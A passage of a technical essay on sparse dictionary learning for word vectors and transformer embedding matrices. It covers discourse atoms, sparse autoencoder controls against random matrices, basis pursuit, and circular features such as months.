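| 5 | operatic, soprano, baritone | humid, winters, summers |

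Without labelled sentences or a dictionary of word senses, the method separated the metal spring from the stream for "spring", and the garment from the drawn match for "tie". Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms are often wrong, and they count both words as examples. The opera atom for "tie" is a mistake, but the climate atom for "spring" seems defensible because spring is also a season.

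The atoms don't match senses one to one. The season sense of "spring" seems to be spread over three atoms, for dates, flowers and weather. Two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport, and none clearly represents fastening, though the one for wires and cables might.

Nearly all the strengths came out positive, although the method allowed negative ones. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics people are discussing explain a word's appearances better than the topics they are not discussing. Positive strengths also make the atoms easier to interpret, since a negative amount of a sense has no clear meaning.

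### Choosing the number of atoms

The theory doesn't determine the number of atoms, m, or the limit per word, k. To choose m, Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm several times from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another, and when they merged two dictionaries and removed the duplicates, about as many atoms were left as in one dictionary. They took this as a sign that about 2,000 was the right number.

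Agreement between runs shows that the atoms don't depend much on the random start, but it is weaker evidence that they are real components of meaning. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, also gives the same directions every time, and few people would expect those to be word senses.

A harder test is to change the training data, which Peng and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and two models that turn whole texts into vectors. When SAEs were trained on different text collections, 26 to 59 per cent of features had a match in the other SAE. For PCA, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. They also found that about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 atoms. These results make it more plausible that sparse dictionaries capture something stable,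 but the vectors represented texts, not words.

A dictionary of 2,000 atoms also doesn't suit every set of English word vectors. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, applied the method to vectors trained on written accounts of more than 300,000 violent deaths in the United States. They tried between 15 and 2,000 atoms and settled on 225, above which the atoms increasingly shared their nearest words and the fit improved little. Their dictionary explained 63 per cent of the variance in the word vectors.

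A small k helps avoid atoms that match a word only by chance. The atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of their strengths add up to at most about the squared length of the vector. For a vector of length 1, five equal strengths would be at most about 0.45 each, and twenty would be at most about 0.22. A vector in a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.2 with the best-aligned of 2,000 random atoms in 300 dimensions. With twenty atoms per word, many of the strengths would therefore be no larger than chance could produce. Real strengths are unequal, so even the weakest of five may be close to this level, which could explain the opera atom.

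Arora and colleagues also tried letting k vary between words, for example with a word's frequency, but a fixed limit of five worked as well. Because the limit is the same for "Paris" as for "tie", we can't count a word's senses by counting the atoms in its code. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues, who also used five, found that a higher limit improved the fit but made the words nearest to each atom less alike.

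About 100 of the 2,000 atoms made no sense. Arora and colleagues excluded them because each either helped represent a very large number of words or had no words close to it. They think such atoms arise because a simple topic model cannot explain patterns that come from grammar and from stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". The violent-death study offers some support, since the researchers labelled several of their 225 atoms "syntactic". The words nearest to the atom labelled "Up" include "roughed", "sobering" and "hooking", which have little in common except that people often put "up" after them.

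### Two tests of the senses

In the word sense induction task of SemEval 2010, a shared competition for language software, a program receives an ambiguous word and about 40 short texts that use it. It has to group the texts so that each group contains one sense. Arora and colleagues first estimated how likely each atom a was to be the one in use when word w appeared in context c:

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | c) / p(a)

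The first factor comes from the atom's strength in the word's code, and the second from how well the atom matches a weighted average of the vectors in the surrounding text. Dividing by p(a) corrects for atoms that match almost any text. Averaging the atoms, weighted by these probabilities, gives a vector for that occurrence of the word, and k-means then groups the occurrences.

The competition used two scores because each can mislead. The F-score tends to favour a small number of groups. If 30 of the 40 texts use one sense and 10 use another, a program that puts them all in one group has an F-score of about 76 without separating anything. Its V-measure is zero, but the V-measure tends to rise with the number of groups. Arora and colleagues compared their results with those of Huang and colleagues (2012), Neelakantan and colleagues (2014) and Mu and colleagues (2017):

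| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10.60 | 38.05 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.00 | 47.26 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2 groups | 7.30 | 57.14 |
| Mu and colleagues, 5 groups | 14.50 | 44.07 |
| Arora and colleagues, 2 groups | 6.1 | 58.55 |
| Arora and colleagues, 4 groups | 9.9 | 51.85 |
| Arora and colleagues, 5 groups | 11.5 | 46.38 |

With four groups, the atoms score higher on both measures than the method of Neelakantan and colleagues, and with five they score higher on both than that of Huang and colleagues. Compared with the method of Mu and colleagues, they have a higher F-score and a lower V-measure at both two groups and five, although the paper's text describes the two-group comparison the other way round. This is a respectable result for a method that takes its senses from ready-made word vectors, but all the V-measures are low on a scale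 that runs to 100. HyperAI's leaderboard *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1* lists a later method, based on the transformer BERT, with a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3. If those figures are right, a model that builds a new representation of the word in each sentence separates senses far better than static atoms do.

In a related test, people had rated the similarity of about 2,000 pairs of words, each word shown in a particular context. Similarity scores computed from the atoms had a rank correlation of 0.652 with the human ratings. Ordinary word2vec skip-gram vectors, which ignore context, reached 0.622, so separating the senses brought only a small gain.

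Arora and colleagues also designed their own test, which they called a police lineup. College students described 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words, using eight related words for each sense. For example, they described the tool sense of "axe" as "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The program receives a word and 20 of these descriptions, and has to pick the ones that describe senses of that word. The rest are taken at random from other words.

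When the program chose four senses, 65 per cent of its choices were correct (precision) and it found 75 per cent of the true senses (recall). The words have 3.5 senses on average, so random guessing would give about 18 per cent precision and 20 per cent recall. Graduate students who were not native English speakers, with seven to ten years' experience of the language, did about as well as the program.

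The score depends on more than the atoms. Arora and colleagues found the atoms too coarse for the task, so their program adds the similarity between a description and the atom to the similarity between the description and the whole word vector. It also uses the atoms of the word's inflected forms, such as "ties" and "tied" for "tie". The whole vector for "bat" should already be somewhat similar to descriptions of both cricket and caves, so part of the score may not come from sparse coding. The false senses also come from random other words, so the program never has to distinguish two closely related meanings.

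WordNet distinguishes far more than 2,000 senses, and adding atoms doesn't close the gap. In *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) found that the atoms became repetitive beyond a few thousand. To get finer distinctions, they combined each atom with a word that uses it and looked for a small cluster of words close to the word, to the atom and to one another. Each cluster represents a finer sense, which has no atom of its own. The method separated Fox the television news station from Fox the film company. It also worked in French and Russian, where they used it to help build dictionaries like WordNet.

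### From word vectors to contextual vectors

Before the idea of discourse atoms, Murphy and colleagues (2012) used sparse coding to find coherent groups of words, and Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied it to existing word vectors to get representations useful in other language tasks. Arora and colleagues then interpreted the atoms as topics and used several atoms to separate the senses of one word. SPINE (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) continued the work on static word vectors. Yun and colleagues (2021) moved to contextual vectors, which a transformer computes separately for each sentence a word appears in. These vectors already include information from the surrounding words, so a dictionary learned from them does not test whether a fixed vector contains several senses.

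Discourse atoms are now used mainly to find topics in large collections of text. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of artificial intelligence, uses them this way and puts the useful limit at 100 or 200 topics. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied the same method to whole sentences, using k-SVD with 2,000 atoms on sentence vectors from a recurrent network.

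A sparse dictionary can also fail to separate senses in sentence vectors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 atoms on the 1,024-dimensional vectors of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The SAE used 32 atoms per sentence and explained about 93 per cent of the variance, and many of its atoms had clear meanings, such as reviews by music critics. But one atom was active for the name Ajax whether the sentence was about the football club, a ship or the figure from Greek myth, even though the rest of each sentence made the meaning clear.

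## Does a transformer's embedding matrix have a real sparse dictionary?

Researchers have done far fewer experiments on the rows of a transformer's embedding matrix than on static word vectors. In his notes on the forum LessWrong, Mendel explains that he keeps returning to this matrix because a list of token frequencies fully describes its input. That makes it easier than elsewhere to tell whether a feature comes from the data or from the model.

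He asks whether the rows are sums of shared directions, given that no earlier layer computed any concepts to pack into them. He reports that SAEs reconstruct the matrix fairly well, but he doesn't treat this as proof, because the matrix has so few rows that reconstruction is much easier than in later layers.

One of the two checks Mendel proposes is to train the same SAE on random embeddings. If it reconstructs them about as well as the real ones, its success comes from the small number of rows, and we have learned nothing about the language model. If it does much worse on the random embeddings, the real matrix has some structure that the SAE can use.

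The other check replaces the SAE's encoder with basis pursuit to see whether the remaining error tends to zero over training. If it does, each row is a sparse combination of shared directions. If the error settles at a very small value, the remainder may just be noise from training. Mendel is most interested in the case where random embeddings do much worse but the error does not go away. The matrix would then contain important structure that the superposition hypothesis doesn't describe, such as tokens arranged in a circle.

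The basis pursuit check only works with a limit on the number of atoms per token, because strict basis pursuit reproduces every row exactly with any dictionary that spans the space. The more practical form minimises

½‖x − Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where a smaller λ gives a smaller error, usually at the cost of more atoms.

If each token had a definite number of concepts, the curve of error against L0 might bend at the point where extra atoms stopped helping much. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this bend in the inner layers of a network and found a smooth curve. They took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments.

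### How much a dictionary can memorise

A dictionary with one atom per token simply copies GPT-2 small's 38.6 million numbers, so the interesting case is a much smaller dictionary. One with 12,288 atoms, or sixteen per dimension, and thirty atoms allowed per token needs 9.4 million numbers for the atoms and 1.5 million for the strengths. Recording which thirty atoms each token uses takes about 300 bits per token, as much as nine 32-bit numbers. The whole description comes to about 11.4 million numbers, or 30 per cent of the matrix. A matrix of independent random numbers almost never has an exact description this short, so if a dictionary of this size reproduced GPT-2's rows exactly, the match would almost certainly not be an accident.

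A trained matrix contains noise, so a sparse dictionary can be expected to match it only approximately, and approximate matches are much easier to get than exact ones. Suppose a row is pure noise, spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and the dictionary's 12,288 atoms point in random directions. The best-aligned atom typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the row, which accounts for 2 per cent of the row's squared length. The next atom accounts for about 2 per cent of what is left, and so on. By this rough calculation, thirty random atoms explain about 45 per cent of the squared length of a row that has no structure.

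A dictionary trained on the noise would do better still, because its atoms could adapt to the particular rows it has to fit. They could adapt a lot because there are so few rows. The embedding matrix has 50,257, about four for each of the 12,288 atoms, and more text would not add any. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors.

### Choosing a fair comparison

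Mendel's first check depends on what "random" means. The simplest choice is to draw every number in the matrix independently from the same distribution, which spreads the rows evenly over all 768 dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that real embeddings are concentrated in a fraction of the available dimensions. That alone makes them easier to reconstruct than the random rows.

If we repeat the calculation with the noise and the atoms confined to the same 200 dimensions, the best-aligned atom has an overlap of about 0.27 and accounts for 7 per cent of the squared length. Thirty atoms then explain about 90 per cent. An SAE could therefore explain 90 per cent of a real matrix and 45 per cent of an evenly spread random one even if the real matrix contained no concepts.

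A better control is a random matrix with the same covariance as the real one. We draw 50,257 rows from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the real rows, then train a dictionary on them with identical settings. The new rows vary as much as the real ones in each direction, but they have no clusters or combinations of concepts. Only the gap between the two dictionaries' reconstruction errors is evidence of structure beyond the mean and covariance.

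Even a large gap doesn't show that the rows are sums of shared atoms. GPT-2's vocabulary contains several versions of many words, such as "season" with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. The rows for these versions lie close together, which wouldn't happen in Gaussian data. If every word had four versions, a dictionary of 12,288 atoms would have almost one atom per word, and it could fit the embedding matrix better than the random one by clustering alone. We should therefore also compare the dictionary with k-means clustering, using the same number of atoms. The claim that tokens share concepts requires the same atoms to appear in many different combinations, and these combinations to fit the rows better than clusters do.

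To test this more directly, we learn the dictionary from 90 per cent of the rows, freeze it, and then look for sparse codes for the remaining 5,026. A dictionary of concepts should be able to describe "scarf" with the clothing atom it learned from "shoe" and "jacket", whereas a dictionary that has memorised individual rows has no atom for a token it was not trained on. Different versions of a word must go in the same part of the split, because otherwise the dictionary could describe "Season" with an atom it memorised from "season".

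We also have to decide whether to weight the rows equally or by how often their tokens appear in text. If the frequency of the nth most common token were proportional to 1/n, which is roughly how words behave, the 12,288 most common tokens would make up about 88 per cent of text. A dictionary could give each of these tokens its own atom and perfectly reconstruct 88 per cent of the frequency-weighted data at an L0 of 1. With equal weights, the same dictionary would perfectly reconstruct only 24 per cent of the data.

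Equal weighting has a different drawback, which is that it gives half the total weight to the rarer half of the tokens, whose rows may be largely leftover noise. In the same idealised vocabulary, these tokens account for only 6 per cent of the text, so their rows get few updates in training. It would still be sensible to learn the dictionary with equal weights and report the error separately for common and rare tokens.

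Some published dictionaries are trained on embedding rows, though the researchers don't describe them that way. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that most modern models apply position inside the attention mechanism instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. In such a model, the residual stream before the first layer is exactly the token's embedding row. An SAE trained on that stream over ordinary text is therefore trained on embedding rows weighted by token frequency, which favours memorising common tokens.

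### Sparse coding of real embedding matrices

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that most research on language model internals has studied activations in the transformer layers. Few published dictionaries have been learned directly from a language model's embedding matrix, though more exist for static word vectors. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) used sparse codes for GloVe vectors. In its code for "motorbike", the top words for one dimension were "vehicles", "cars" and "armored", while the top words for another were "kool", "electrons" and "pulpit". *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) found qualitatively similar atoms across several sets of word vectors.

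*VASAE* (2026) learns a dictionary for the residual stream after each layer, with one atom for every token in the vocabulary. A term in the loss ties the atoms to the token embeddings, so each atom comes labeled with a token. But because the method treats each token embedding as a single unit, it can't be used to test whether the embeddings themselves break down into parts.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) ran the most direct test of the rows in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of four small BERT models, three models trained on simple children's stories, and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. They centred the rows and used eight atoms per dimension, which would be 6,144 atoms for GPT-2 small. They found the codes with a greedy method, similar to orthogonal matching pursuit, that stopped when no remaining atom was strong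 enough.

They did not want to rely on L0, because in tests on artificial data it overestimated the true number of features. Their preferred measure, the normalised loss, is

(squared error + λ × total strength) / (λ × largest strength)

where each quantity is an average over the rows. If the reconstruction is perfect and a token uses one atom at full strength and two at half strength, the normalised loss is 2, while L0 is 3. On artificial data with a known answer, the measure was close to the truth for values below about 20 and levelled off above that. It also clearly separated sparse sums from three kinds of data that were not sparse sums of features.

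For every model, the dictionary explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, and the normalised loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian distribution. The estimated number of active features rose with the size of the embedding, but more slowly than the size itself. Deng and colleagues looked at two GPT-2 tokens with clear meanings and listed the tokens that used each of their three strongest atoms most:

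| Token | Atom | Some of the tokens that use it most | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "season" | 1 | episode, podcast, flashbacks | TV and radio shows |
| "season" | 2 | winter, autumn, Halloween | Yearly seasons |
| "season" | 3 | year, decade, month | Lengths of time |
| "physics" | 1 | math, chemistry, particles | Physical sciences |
| "physics" | 2 | psychology, economics, theology | Fields of study |
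| "physics" | 3 | galaxies, asteroid, astronomers | Astronomy |

The 30 rows closest to "season" itself are much more mixed. They include "playoff", "winter" and "podcast", along with strings such as "StreamerBot" that have no obvious connection to the others. The atoms divide most of these rows into sensible groups, although none of the top three atoms is clearly about sport. This resembles the k-SVD result for "spring", but here the embeddings come from a transformer.

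The comparison with random data is much weaker evidence than the examples. A standard Gaussian is an easy control because it has the same variance in every direction. If the embeddings have fewer effective dimensions than the Gaussian, they would have a lower normalised loss even without sparse structure. The researchers also chose the two example tokens themselves. The experiment does establish that a dictionary far smaller than the vocabulary can explain most of the variance with atoms that make sense, so the dictionary isn't simply copying every row. It leaves open how much of the 90 per cent a random matrix with the same covariance would reach.

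Deng and colleagues also compared layers, using activations from the four BERT models on 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Sparsity fell over the following layers and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model represents more high-level features in its middle layers and, at the end, keeps only those it needs for its prediction. A simpler explanation for the embedding layer is that the same embedding rows recur throughout the text, with some variation for position, whereas a later layer has a different vector for each context. An SAE or any other dictionary can represent repeated vectors with few atoms by learning them individually.

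### Interpretable atoms from random networks

An atom that groups related tokens, such as "yearly seasons", is evidence of learned structure in the rows, because nobody would expect a random matrix to put "winter" near "autumn". Researchers often judge SAEs by a broader measure, whether a language model can describe when an atom is active, but random networks do well on it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first released the work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and revised it in January 2026. Each SAE had 64 atoms per dimension, used 32 at a time, and saw 100 million tokens of text. The researchers compared the trained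 models with several altered versions:

- one with every weight, including the embeddings, replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- one with noise everywhere except the embedding and output matrices
- one with the original weights from before any training
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave a token a fresh random vector each time it occurred

A language model wrote a description of each atom from examples, then used it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the atom. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, whether or not the randomised version had kept its trained embeddings. The control scored near chance.

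An SAE can learn an atom for a token that has the same random vector every time it occurs, and "the word 'season'" accurately describes such an atom. In the control, the vector changes at each occurrence, so the SAE has nothing consistent to learn. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models it was mostly concentrated on one or a few tokens, while in the trained models it became more spread out in later layers.

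Their largest SAE had room to do this for every token. It had 4,096 dimensions and 262,144 atoms, for a vocabulary of about 50,000. The SAE for the smallest model had 32,768 atoms, fewer than the number of tokens, and its randomised versions scored relatively low. Model size also changed, so atoms per token may not fully explain the difference. The difference still suggests that we should judge an embedding dictionary only by the atoms that group different words, not by those that respond to a single token.

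In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In some runs they fixed all the atoms at random directions, so only the encoder could learn. In others the atoms could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. With 160 atoms per token, an ordinary SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, an SAE with restricted atoms 79 per cent, and an SAE with fixed atoms 58 per cent.

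The figure for fixed atoms is consistent with the calculation for random directions above, in which a large random dictionary explains a good part of almost any data. Restricted atoms were also nearly as easy to describe as freely learned ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for one type of SAE. A direction that overlaps only slightly with several related concepts may be enough to pick out sensible examples. Running the same comparison on an embedding matrix would take little compute and would show how much of the fit depends on learning the atoms.

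### When the dictionary is wrong

Basis pursuit can account for the overlap between atoms, which caused the half-strength readings in the triangle example. But it needs a dictionary already, and a recent study suggests that SAEs go wrong in learning the dictionary.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats recovering the features' strengths and directions as separate questions, as Shi and colleagues do. If we know the directions, we can recover the strengths when few features are active and the directions are different enough that no two sparse combinations of them coincide. This requires on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, for k active features out of m. A linear decoder with a small allowed error needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions.

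With a million concepts, 100 of them active, these formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. With 12,288 atoms, thirty of them active per token, they give about 180 and 1,600, and GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions fall between these two figures. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the results are only a guide. They suggest that if we had the true dictionary, we could recover the thirty strengths from a token's row with a method like basis pursuit, but not with a linear probe.

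To study both questions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial data with known directions. They compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that starts with all the strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error and shrinks them slightly towards zero, until they stop changing much. They tested the methods on new combinations of features. For instance, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, as might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test.

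Given the true directions, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested. SAEs did not, and replacing their encoder with FISTA didn't close the gap, because their atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. A classical method similar to k-SVD alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary. It found better directions than the SAEs in small problems, but it also failed when the number of features became large.

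So if the error in Mendel's basis pursuit check on GPT-2's matrix stays well above zero, the rows may have structure outside the superposition hypothesis. Or they may be exact sparse sums of directions that the SAE failed to find, in which case basis pursuit with the SAE's atoms fails too. To tell these apart, we can make an artificial matrix of 50,257 rows from 12,288 known directions, using thirty per row and adding some noise, and run the whole procedure on it. The procedure's failure on the real matrix counts against the hypothesis only if it recovers the known directions from the artificial one.

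Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test with activations in mind. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active in each vector, and gave the SAEs the correct number of atoms and the correct L0. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9 per cent.

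In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common features. At the frequencies used, in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the rarest feature would appear in less than one token on average and the most common in about 3,200. A dictionary of the embedding matrix may therefore find broad properties like the plural but miss concepts that only a few dozen tokens share.

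Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their approach on activations from real models. There, they could only judge it by how well the feature strengths it found predicted known properties of the text. With a learned dictionary, solving for each vector separately did better than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method without labels to beat a probe on the raw activations. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the dictionary had the right directions.

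A better algorithm may not be enough either, because the dictionary with the lowest error can be wrong. Suppose "plural" and "person" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Of ten tokens, eight, like "teachers", are the sum of both, one is "plural" alone, and one is "person" alone. The dictionary has two atoms, and each token may use only one. With the true directions as atoms, each of the eight mixed tokens leaves a squared error of 1, for a total of 8. If one atom points along the sum and the other along "plural", the "person" token leaves an error of 0.5 and the other nine fit perfectly.

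Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) give a general analysis of this effect in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. In their model, when the best SAE for a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE that keeps them apart must use more atoms or have a larger error. The penalty depends on how often the concepts occur together. They assume that concepts are perpendicular and that atoms are simple sums of them, so the exact penalties don't carry over to real models. In an experiment with four concepts and three atoms, they started an SAE with atoms that each nearly matched a single concept, and training turned them into mixtures.

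Concepts in a vocabulary often occur together. For example, most surnames are capitalised, and most names of months are also nouns. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a plural-noun feature in Pythia-70m's embedding matrix that responds most to words for groups of people and organisations, such as "teachers", "farmers" and "companies". This feature may be a mixture of such concepts. Demanding lower error at the same L0 produces these mixtures, so it can't remove them. Including tokens that have one concept without the other, and checking how the dictionary represents them, helps more.

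### Agreement between runs

For word vectors, Arora and colleagues found a large overlap between runs from different random starts. For SAEs on transformer activations, the results are mixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, and found that they shared only 30 per cent of their features. They concluded that we should treat an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

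Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. To compare two dictionaries, they pair each atom in one with an atom in the other so as to maximize total similarity, then average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations reached an average of 0.80. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

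Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking on real models, where TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the usual penalty, even at the same sparsity. The models, dictionary sizes and measures all differed. An average similarity of 0.80 can come from a dictionary in which half the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a similarity of only 0.6, which few people would call a match. For comparison, an atom's best match among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15.

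Song and colleagues also adapt a uniqueness theorem that, like that of Peng and colleagues, requires far more data than a vocabulary provides. It needs a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² vectors, where m is the number of atoms, k is the number active at once, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 12,288 atoms, that is 151 million vectors even if each uses only one atom.

Agreement alone is also too easy with so few rows, because two dictionaries that each memorised the vocabulary, one atom per token, would agree perfectly. We would therefore want agreement among atoms that several words share, and less agreement between dictionaries trained the same way on a random matrix with the same covariance.

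Differences between individual atoms can also overstate how much two runs disagree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each atom was to have a similar counterpart in a new run. The stable atoms carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare strings of text. Yet groups of unstable atoms tended to lie in the same small subspace across runs, which each run divided differently.

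A set of rows that fills a plane evenly would behave like this. Any two linearly independent atoms in the plane can describe the rows, and a sparse code may use three or more, at angles that depend on the random start. For example, if the twelve months lay around a circle, one run might produce atoms for winter and summer and another for spring and autumn. Comparing individual atoms would suggest that neither run had found any structure, even though both had found the plane.

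## Could the embedding matrix be organised in another way?

If the rows for the months lie around a circle, a sparse dictionary can reconstruct them perfectly without revealing the circle. Several other arrangements could also be mistaken for sparse sums of concepts.

### Twelve months on a circle

Put the months on a circle of radius 1, 30 degrees apart, starting with January at 0 degrees. Counting January as month 0, month j is the vector (cos 30j°, sin 30j°). Two perpendicular atoms reproduce all twelve months exactly if strengths can be negative. January, April, July and October lie on the axes and need one atom each, and the other eight months need both. The table compares this with dictionaries that use a single atom per month, at a positive strength:

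| Dictionary | Atoms | Average L0 | Average total strength | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 2 | 1.67 | 1.24 | 0 |
| One atom per three months | 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| One atom per two months | 6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| One atom per month | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it would need four atoms for the two axes, one for each direction along each axis. Both dictionaries reconstruct the months exactly, but the SAE also penalises total strength, which is lower with one atom per month than with the axes. If the SAE has atoms to spare, its loss is therefore lower with twelve atoms than with the two coordinates that generated the data. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the twelve atoms and their strengths take 9,228 numbers, while two axes and the months' coordinates take 1,560. In the twelve-atom dictionary, only the angles between the atoms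 show the order of the months.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift split it into parts that either are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible in either way, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take, but both can be nonzero at once.

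To find such features, they grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

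These circles are in hidden layers, so they don't show that the embedding rows also form circles. The rows might, because the embedding matrix is trained on the same data as the hidden layers, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work in which similar geometry arises from statistical regularities in the data.

Gupta and colleagues also question whether the weekday circle is a continuous feature. When they moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

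The regions where the model was least sensitive to changes extended outwards through the weekdays like seven spokes. A spoke is one direction with a varying strength, as an atom is, so one atom per weekday may match the model's behaviour better than a position on a circle does. But if seven spokes are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours have an overlap of 0.62, and the superposition hypothesis assumes directions that overlap only slightly. An embedding matrix could contain only separate points on the circle, because no token lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

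### Dictionaries of subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out when a dictionary has to split a feature. Suppose a feature of strength t occupies d dimensions, and the dictionary may use only k atoms for it, with k less than d. To keep every error below ε, the number of atoms must be at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

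where C doesn't depend on ε. For a full circle and one atom at a time, the exponent is 1, so a tenfold smaller error takes about ten times as many atoms. Allowing negative strengths, 16 atoms bring every point of a unit circle within 0.1, and 158 bring every point within 0.01. Twelve months never need more than six, one for each pair of opposite months. The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of its space, which a few tokens cannot do, so an embedding matrix does not force endless splitting.

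If the dictionary may use d atoms at once, d perpendicular atoms are enough, but the usual penalty still favours adding more. Take a point with large positive coordinates on two perpendicular atoms, and a loss of half the squared error plus λ times the total strength:

1. The penalty shrinks both strengths by λ, which leaves an error of λ along each axis.
2. A new atom halfway between the two has a dot product of about 1.41λ with this error.
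3. Using the new atom at a small strength δ reduces the error term by about 1.41λδ and increases the penalty by only λδ, so the loss falls.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for the usual penalty, and the proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

An alternative called SASA learns groups of atoms. For each vector, it keeps the few groups with the largest total response and doesn't penalize the number of active atoms within a group. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group. One group of two atoms could represent the whole circle of months.

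For GPT-2 small, SASA had 4,096 groups of six atoms and could use twenty groups at a time. The ordinary SAEs used for comparison had the same number of atoms and used 120 at once. One test was to predict the exact word within each of ten families, such as weekdays and countries, from at most six atoms. The predictions were right 86 per cent of the time with SASA and 69 per cent with the best ordinary SAE. SASA's reconstructions were slightly worse for predicting the next token, scoring 98.7 per cent against 99.7, and its groups were somewhat harder to describe in words. In Mistral 7B, one group arranged the months in a complete ring, in calendar order.

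Dalili and Mahdavi used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 8 of Mistral 7B, so their results don't show whether subspaces describe embedding rows well. Someone applying SASA to the rows would have to count coordinates as well as groups. Twenty groups of six coordinates use 120 numbers to describe a row of only 768, which is enough to fit a lot of noise. A comparison with a random matrix of matching covariance would be as necessary here as it is for single atoms.

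### Concepts inside concepts

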